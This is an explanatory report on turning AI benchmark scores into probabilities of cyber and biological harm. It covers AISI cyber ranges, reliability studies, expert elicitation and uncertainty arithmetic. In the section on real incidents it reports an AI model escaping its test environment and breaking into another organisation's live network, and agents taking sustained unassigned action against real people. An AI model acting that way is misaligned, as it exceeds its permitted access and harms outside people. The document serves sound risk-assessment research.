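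The ranges also leave out much of what protects a real company. In the tests of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model already had access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its computers, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several gaps. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack. One important Windows defence was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

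A simple calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of those two things happens succeeds with probability

P = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 30%, as in the first Mythos Preview result, and there are no defenders, d is 0 and the attacker eventually succeeds. P falls to 46% if defenders catch half of the failed attempts, and to 32% if they catch 90%, which is barely above the 30% chance for a single attempt. These detection rates are invented, and AISI's tests don't estimate the real ones. Defenders might also lower p by interrupting attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

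The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similarly limited conclusion from Zero Energy. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Criminals can choose their targets, so a model that fails against a well-defended bank could still do serious damage to neglected systems.

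The danger also depends on how much an attack costs. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The ransomware groups in the earlier example have about $1 million each, so the cost of running the model would hardly limit how many networks they could attack. But AISI had disabled the model's safeguards for the test, so the groups would still need access to a model this strong without its safeguards.

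### Success once and success every time

An average score can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose two models each score 70%. The first always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. The second has a 70% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, nobody could tell them apart. With five attempts, the first model still solves 70% of the tasks, while the second solves 99.8% at least once but only 17% all five times.

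Researchers at Princeton University measured this property in widely used AI models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and calculated

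outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that a model always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, including the newest, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose quickly. As well as consistency, it covers how well a model handles rephrased instructions and how accurately it estimates its own chance of being right. Many models still failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. However, the most recent models broke the customer-service rules less often.

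Rabanser and colleagues tested only two benchmarks, each with a single software setup. On one benchmark they used only 26 of the 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated consistency, so the first published consistency figures need some caution. None of the tasks involved attacks, so it is unclear how far the results apply to hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which suggests that a strong model can be very consistent on a particular hard task.

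Whether unreliability makes a model safer depends on the consequences of failure. A criminal probing thousands of unguarded systems can try again within minutes, so the risk depends on the chance of at least one success across many attempts. A failed laboratory procedure may waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and a model trying to evade its operators may get only one chance before they shut it down. In those cases, a model that succeeds only sometimes is much less dangerous. In accidents, the failures themselves cause the harm. An agent that handles a company's database correctly 99 times and deletes it on the hundredth can do serious damage despite its high score.

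### What real incidents can show

Real incidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on artificial tasks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. In other cases, nobody intended an attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how, in July, an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, an event now known as the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells cyber services, but OpenAI has confirmed that its own agents were probably responsible. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real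 people, which was not part of their task.

One such case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. After July, nobody can reasonably argue that an AI agent cannot break into a live network without a person directing each step, and any risk model that gives that event a probability of zero is wrong. But incidents are much weaker evidence of whether the right probability is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

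Even a complete count of attacks leaves their underlying rate uncertain when the count is small. Suppose investigators found every AI-assisted attack of a certain kind and counted three in a year. If such attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.6 to 8.8 a year. Real counts are far from complete, because victims may not notice an attack, disclose it, or know whether the attackers used AI. Three known cases would mean about six attacks if the public learns of half of them, and about 150 if it learns of one in fifty. Growing interest in AI can also increase the number of reports even if the number of attacks stays the same.

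Calculating a success rate also requires knowing the number of attempts, and failed attempts rarely become public. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, since some AI-assisted attacks would have succeeded without AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious cyber activity. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, and investigators can see the attacks, so combining their records could help with both problems.

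The record is even less informative about catastrophes. None of these incidents came close to killing thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But by the rule of three, two years without such an event only let us conclude with 95% confidence that the average rate is below 1.5 a year, and every serious estimate is already far below that.

### Do benchmarks overstate or understate the danger?

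The best argument that benchmarks overstate the danger is that they leave out steps at which an attack can fail, as well as being tidier than real work. For example, if a biological attack has five necessary steps and AI makes four of them easy, the fifth still determines whether a novice succeeds. In the laboratory trial, many participants managed to grow cells, but completion rates stayed low because participants had difficulty assembling DNA and producing the virus.

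There is also good evidence that tests understate what attackers could do. Testers limit computing budgets, and the scores depend on those limits. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on AISI's first two ranges and finds that performance rises steadily each time the budget is multiplied, with no sign of a plateau. When AISI estimates cyber time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, because without a limit they solve too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens on Zero Energy. AISI called the model's result there "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better software or a bigger budget might improve it.

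Most benchmarks also test a model alone, while attackers can combine it with human skill. AISI reports that when it used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that involved more human work gave clearer results. Human involvement can also make performance worse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models. More practice or better software could then increase uplift even if the models did not improve. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one such change, from chatbots that give a novice instructions to carry out to agents that can write and run the commands themselves.

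The two sides disagree partly about how long the missing steps will remain obstacles. In cyber attacks, most steps take place on computers, so an agent can attempt them directly, and agents have rapidly improved at completing long sequences of them on the ranges. The main untested obstacle is an alert defender, and many organisations don't have one. For cyber attacks, low scores from older models or small budgets are therefore more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it. In biology, someone still has to do the physical work, and the only large trial found at most a modest benefit from models that are now more than a year old. High scores on written biology tests are therefore weak evidence that a novice could make a weapon. They are more worrying when the model's user already has the practical skill and lacks only the knowledge, but neither biology study tested such users.

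## How do experts turn scores into probabilities, and how far do they disagree?

Without data linking benchmark scores to harm, any probability of harm has to rest on judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine numerical judgements from specialists. Nuclear regulators use it for accidents that are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past records. The panels that have tried it on AI are small, and some of their members' estimates differ by as much as the effect they are trying to estimate.

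### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI, which produced the ransomware figures, first tried the procedure on a single step of a cyber attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a criminal group that sends carefully targeted emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the group's chance of successfully creating and deploying the malware. They assumed that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model's abilities.

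As a baseline, the experts received a 25% chance of success for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. A benchmark score can indicate the hardest task a model can solve only if models solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty. They mostly do, and rarely solve a slow task while failing the quicker ones. Only four of Cybench's 40 tasks took people longer than the slowest task in the pilot, so a model that solved all the others would score 90%.

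The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that saturates the benchmark. Very few people contributed to these figures. SaferAI invited twenty specialists and eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through the two-hour workshop. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people.

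The researchers split the experts into two groups, each with people from both public and private organisations. The table gives the average of each group's final estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Task | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploit a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
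| Get a forbidden command past a filter | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Break out of a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Bypass a web application's firewall | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

On the hardest task, the three people in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%. None of these answers lies within the published range of 40–65%, which describes the average across both groups. That average depends on who happened to stay. It was 58%, but would have been about 51% if two people from Group A and three from Group B had stayed, with the same opinions.

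Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve difficult problems would help them greatly. Group B replied that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. This is the dispute about construct validity from the previous section, and here it accounts for a difference of 34 percentage points. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of the same kind would not settle the dispute. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter, and they recommend uplift studies, which leave experts with less to infer.

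The discussions may have widened the split. On the fourth task, the two groups' averages were 18 percentage points apart before discussion and 25 points apart afterwards, mainly because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have found close agreement on either a large effect or a small one, depending on the group.

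Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Others doubted that the time a task takes people measures its difficulty, since a task can take hours because it is tedious. All three remaining members of Group A gave the 123-minute task an estimate no higher than the one they gave the 42-minute task. Several participants also noticed that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

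Cybench scores have risen a lot since then. SaferAI's later cyber study puts GPT-4o at 12.5% in May 2024 and the models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 20%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, Murray and colleagues give 55% in one place and 60% in another. AI models have since carried out complete attacks on AISI's simulated networks, so a model that saturates Cybench is probably no longer hypothetical. The estimate for the hardest tasks, on which the two groups differed most, is therefore the one that now matters.

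### The IDEA protocol

Both SaferAI studies follow the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the others' answers, and answer again.

1. Investigate: each expert reads the material and makes a first estimate alone, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and talk them over with a facilitator.
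3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and nobody presses the experts to agree. For each task in the pilot, they had seven and a half minutes to read, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

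Under the full protocol, experts give four numbers each time: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. An expert might put the chance of getting into a network at 60%, with a range of 40% to 80% and 70% confidence in that range. Experts who choose their own range and then state their confidence in it are supposed to be less overconfident than experts who are all asked for a 90% interval.

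The researchers then fit a probability distribution to each expert's numbers. This matters because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can differ from the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits. In the ransomware example, the most likely number of criminal groups is 10, in a range from 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 are the limits, the mean is (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. An analyst who simply used the best guess would understate the expected number of groups by a quarter, although no expert had made a mistake.

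### The study of December 2025

For the larger study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on the ransomware scenario, which has ten uncertain inputs, each needing an estimate for five levels of AI ability. That would have meant 50 sets of numbers and reasons per person in each round, so the researchers left out inputs whose baseline probability was already 85% or more. The experts made their estimates in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), and then revised them. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, which helps to explain why most of the experts approached declined.

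This time they also used a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The experts' estimates rose more steeply across its tasks than across Cybench's. This may be because BountyBench is better evidence about attacks, or only because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a step with a 60% chance of success can improve by a factor of 1.67 at most. There is no similar limit on the number of criminal groups that might take up ransomware if AI made it easy, so one expert can estimate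 15 and another 150. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about that number.

Two sets of answers suggest that some experts were not using all the information they were given. One person's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. If everyone has the same information, an expert who disagrees with the rest has a reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Experts with low correlations were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones, and a method that accepts every stated range without adjustment will let them distort the result.

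A high correlation doesn't show that an expert is right, because the test compares the experts only with one another. Murray and colleagues point out that all of them might be far from the true value. An expert who is certain but far from the group may be overconfident, or may be the only one who understands the problem.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose each of N experts makes an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

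variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

As with related test questions, correlation reduces how much information each extra expert adds. If ρ is 0.5, nine experts provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Adding experts shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first.

The variance among the experts' answers is only σ² × (1 − ρ), because a shared error shifts all the answers together. If ρ rises to 0.9, their answers spread about a third as widely as independent answers would, but the typical error of their average is still 95% of a single expert's. Sharing more errors therefore makes experts agree more closely, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

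Nobody knows ρ for a panel on AI risk, but it is probably well above zero, because the members read the same reports and the organisers give them the same briefing, baseline and task descriptions. If the pilot's baseline of 25% was wrong, for example, every member was given the same wrong figure.

### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models need thousands of estimates, and the human panel dealt with only one of the models. For the rest, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and gave one to each copy of Claude. Each copy broke the benchmark task into steps, judged how hard the steps were, and gave a best guess and a range. The simulated experts did only one round of estimates because a second had changed little in early trials. One human specialist checked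 the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the nine people's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the inputs are multiplied, so three quantities that are each 55% lower reduce the total risk by a factor of eleven. In places, the two sets of estimates of the added risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

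The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. All five were the same model given different descriptions, rather than people with different careers, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The formula above would then predict a narrow spread whether or not their estimates were right. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the prompt said that the model being assessed could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts avoided this, perhaps only because they saw all the tasks at once and could keep their answers in order.

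Eight of SaferAI's nine risk models take their estimates of AI's effect from simulation, which gave much lower quantities than people did in the one case where anyone compared the two. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated figures may understate the risk throughout. That conclusion depends on the people's estimates being more accurate, and no record of AI-assisted ransomware is good enough to show whether they were.

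### The survey on computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The two most damaging recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both struck in 2017 after someone leaked attack code written by the US National Security Agency. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They call such code an "elite exploit", meaning that it needs no action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control and works against widely used software. They argue that writing an elite exploit is the main obstacle to launching such a worm.

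Their survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what would happen if AI removed that obstacle. It asked respondents to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. They were also to suppose that anyone could download the model without safeguards. Respondents were therefore converting an imagined uplift result into probabilities, and such a result is closer to the harm than a benchmark score.

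Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Only four experts answered the second, around the end of the year. The organisers recruited the experts by convenience sampling, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' own estimates, so the estimates could not anchor their answers. They had no chance to discuss their answers.

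The median expert put the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 at 41% under this condition, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, about three times the figure without it. The two groups gave similar estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk, but their implied baselines differed, at about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. Past events are too few to show which baseline is better. Halstead and Righetti estimate that one worm since 2009 has reached $10 billion, and one event in 16 years is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 600 years to one every three years.

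Respondents also gave probabilities for different amounts of total worm damage in 2026, from which the researchers calculated expected damage. Without the new AI ability, the medians were $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters. With it, they were $67 billion and $33 billion. But the historical average is only about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call the baseline answers implausible.

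The difficulty of judging very small probabilities probably explains some of the excess. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Depending on where in that range the damage falls, this answer alone adds roughly $3 billion to $5 billion to the expected total, several times the historical average. Few people can intuitively tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here that difference changes the expected total by billions of dollars a year.

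Halstead and Righetti prefer their other methods, including a risk model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage. That model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added damage from the first major worm. Their own estimates and the two groups' medians are generally of the same order of magnitude, which they present as broad agreement. But the three sets of estimates differed substantially on which attackers would do the damage, from lone hackers to leading states. Similar totals provide only weak support for each other when they assume different attackers, and the defences a government would need depend on which estimate is right about the attackers.

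The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic has since developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late. They do not think the condition has been met, because no such model is publicly available without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that releasing one for free download would meet it.

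### The forecast for epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) describes the largest of these exercises, a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then revised their estimates for each of 13 hypothetical findings about AI in early 2026. One was that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

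The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the institute had OpenAI's o3 tested and found that it had already matched the best team by April 2025.

Safeguards changed the median estimate almost as much as AI abilities did. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

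Two of these answers look odd together. The median risk was 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus and 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though the first is much closer to an epidemic. The difference is small and medians are noisy, so it may mean little. But it suggests that people answer each question separately, from a general impression of "substantially more dangerous", rather than from a single consistent model.

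GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar conversion from a different starting point. It considers an AI that lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also does well in a study of how an attack would be carried out. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This sixfold increase is close to the fivefold one in the larger survey, but the two do not confirm each other, because GovAI's estimate covers a narrower event and assumes a much greater AI ability.

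### Forecasts that met a result

None of the forecasts of catastrophe can be checked against an outcome yet, but the laboratory trial with novices has a result, which the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, breaks down their predictions by profession.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
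|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Their median estimate was several times too high, so averaging their answers would not have removed the error. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The 30 biosecurity experts were more accurate than the virologists but less accurate than the forecasters. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, so the result is some reason for caution about choosing a panel by subject knowledge alone, but it does not prove that forecasters are better.

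The same people also estimated the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans in 2028, defined as 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier forecast, because some of the respondents were different and the earlier question concerned results in 2026. But anyone who had planned to adopt the higher figure once a model passed the test would have found that a later panel did not share it.

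Individual respondents disagreed much more than either figure suggests. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor of 200. The virology result was supposed to change the risk by a factor of five.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that opinions on this risk had moved much closer together. The trial gave evidence about novices in a laboratory, but it did not measure how many people want to start an epidemic or whether they would be stopped. Some of the convergence may therefore have come from people moving towards the group's view.

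Their forecasts for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models were close together. The median forecast for the success rate of novices with AI was 7%, and half the respondents gave forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial of that size could by chance produce a result anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

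## What happens to the uncertainty when the steps are multiplied?

After experts estimate a number for each step towards a harm, analysts multiply the numbers together. The uncertainty in the result depends partly on how uncertain each number is and partly on whether the errors share a cause. The errors often share a cause when the estimate starts from a benchmark, because the same score influences the number for every step.

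### The product rule

If a harm requires n steps, s₁ to sₙ, the probability that all of them happen is

P(all steps) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. This makes the rule exact, however closely the steps are related. Suppose half of all firms are badly protected. Attackers always get into these firms and spread across their networks, but always fail at both steps at well-protected firms. The chance of getting in is 50%, and the chance of spreading, given that they got in, is 100%, so the product is correctly 50%. Someone who forgot the condition would use 50% for both steps and get 25%.

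Analysts can only estimate these probabilities, and the errors in their estimates can be correlated even when each probability is conditioned on the earlier steps. For example, an analyst who overrates criminals' technical skill will probably set several of the probabilities too high.

### Four uncertain multipliers

Suppose a risk model multiplies four quantities: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage per success. Each estimate has a 90% interval that runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, and each quantity has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that can't be negative and have no upper limit, so it suits probabilities only when they are well below 100%.

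Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so the natural logarithm of each quantity has a standard deviation σ of ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.67. If the errors in any two quantities have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for the product of n quantities is

σ_total = σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Suppose four quantities are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. If their errors are independent, the interval for their product is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as the interval for one quantity, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the interval is four times as wide and the factor is 3⁴, or 81. For a central estimate of $1 billion a year, the 90% interval is about $110 million to $9 billion with independent errors and $12 million to $81 billion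 with perfectly correlated ones.

The central estimate here is the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The mean is higher:

mean = median × exp(σ_total² / 2)

If the damage is nine times the median, it exceeds the median by eight times the median's value, but if it is one-ninth of the median, it falls short by less than the median's value. High results therefore raise the mean more than low results reduce it, and the difference grows as the distribution widens.

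| Correlation between errors | 90% interval either side of the median | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 9 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | Factor of 32 | 9.3 | 85% |
| 1 | Factor of 81 | 35 | 91% |

Two analysts who agree on all four estimates and their ranges could still report expected damage of $2.4 billion and $35 billion a year, because one assumed the errors were independent and the other assumed they share a common cause.

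### One score behind every step

Shared error matters even when analysts ignore the ranges and multiply only their best estimates, as some do. Suppose a harm requires four steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on facts nobody knows yet. The best single estimate for each step is 0.5. If the four unknowns are independent, the probability of the harm is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If one unknown fact makes all four probabilities high or all four low, the probability of the harm is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or about 33%.

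For two uncertain probabilities X and Y, the general rule is

mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

Multiplying the best estimates for each step leaves out the covariance between their errors. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, this covariance is positive and the product is too low, even if each estimate is right on average.

A misleading benchmark score creates this kind of dependence. If a poor harness hides much of what a model can do, experts who rely on the score will underestimate how much the model helps criminals write attack code, obtain administrator rights and attack more firms in a week. If the model has memorised the answers, they will tend to overestimate all three.

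The more of each error that comes from the score, the more strongly the errors are correlated. If the score accounts for half the variance in each of the four quantities above (on the logarithmic scale), and the rest is independent, the correlation is 0.5 and the product is uncertain by a factor of 32. In a longer chain the shared error dominates, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the independent errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number.

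Dependence between errors matters much less when experts are fairly sure about each step. If each of four probabilities is either 60% or 75%, the chance of the harm is 21% with independent errors and 22% with shared ones. Dependence matters more for steps that could turn out to be nearly impossible or nearly certain, and for quantities without an upper limit.

The steps can share causes other than scores. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay by a specialist in modelling inference, gives the example of incentives to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Strong incentives make people more likely both to build such a system and to use it.

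The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, the structured arguments developers have begun to write to show that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence. If ten claims must all hold and each has a 95% chance of being true, the argument has about a 60% chance of holding when the doubts are independent, and a 95% chance when the same possible flaw lies behind all ten.

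### SaferAI's nine networks

SaferAI's cyber study is the most detailed attempt so far to combine such numbers for AI risks. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state espionage, each as a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which variables depend on which others, with a probability distribution for each variable given those it depends on.

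Each network starts from the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can solve in one try. Arrows lead from there to the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of each attack step and the damage per success. Where an attacker could use either of two techniques for a step, the network combines them with the rule for independent alternatives:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

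Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random values for each uncertain input, then turns the experts' ranges into a distribution for the whole scenario:

1. Set the level of AI ability and choose one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every input from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers.
3. Multiply the values to get an expected yearly damage.
4. Repeat many times and examine the spread of the results.

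Taking all the inputs from one expert at a time preserves the correlation between answers for different steps, which is lost when experts' answers are mixed. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives each step 0.1. Multiplying each expert's answers separately and averaging the two results gives 33%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either expert gives an average of 6%, because seven in eight draws combine answers from both experts into a set that neither believes.

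This method captures only part of the dependence between inputs. Once the simulation has chosen an expert and a level of AI ability, the published network draws each input independently. An expert's uncertainty about how skilled criminals are should shift several of that expert's answers together, but the simulation varies each answer separately. The main results also fix AI ability at one of two levels, that of the best models of late 2025 or that of a model that saturates both benchmarks. The network could accept a range of levels to represent error in the benchmark score, but the published spread reflects only the uncertainty experts would still have if the score were exactly right.

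With the models of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for fraudulent emails, where the simulated experts predicted that AI would help personalise messages and research victims. Estimated risk was higher still for a model that saturates the benchmarks.

In nearly every scenario, the distribution also became wider as AI ability increased. In the ransomware scenario, the only one that human experts estimated, the extremes became more pronounced at higher levels of ability, and more than three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean, as in the rows with correlated errors in the table above. The simulated experts' answers for the same scenario did not show this steady growth in the extremes.

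Murray and colleagues then tested whether one input was responsible for the spread by measuring how much the distribution of total risk changes when a single input is known. No input stood out, and all four groups (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed about equally. Research on any one of them would therefore reduce the uncertainty only modestly. In the earlier example with four independent multipliers, learning the exact value of one multiplier reduces the uncertainty in the product from a factor of 9 to about 6.7.

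They also asked which inputs caused the increase in risk. In a model that multiplies its inputs, each input's share of the increase is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. If attempts rise by half and the chance of getting in rises from 60% to 70%, attempts account for 72% of the increase. No single input was the main cause in every scenario, and attempts per attacker were not the largest cause in any.

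### Why risk appeared to fall

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk was lower with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

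For example, the baseline estimate of 10 ransomware groups, with limits of 1 and 40, has a mean of 13.5, as calculated earlier. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will attract more criminals and gives a most likely value of 12, with limits of 8 and 16. The mean of this new estimate is also 12. The expert has raised the best guess by 20%, but the mean used in the risk model falls by 11%. Several changes of this kind, multiplied together, can produce a large fall in total risk that no expert predicted.

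Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers, for several reasons. Using language models as experts is still experimental, and public data on attacks is poor, especially on failed ones. The experts' ranges may also give too little weight to rare and extremely costly attacks, which can make up much of the expected harm. The networks also leave out new defences and alternative routes of attack.

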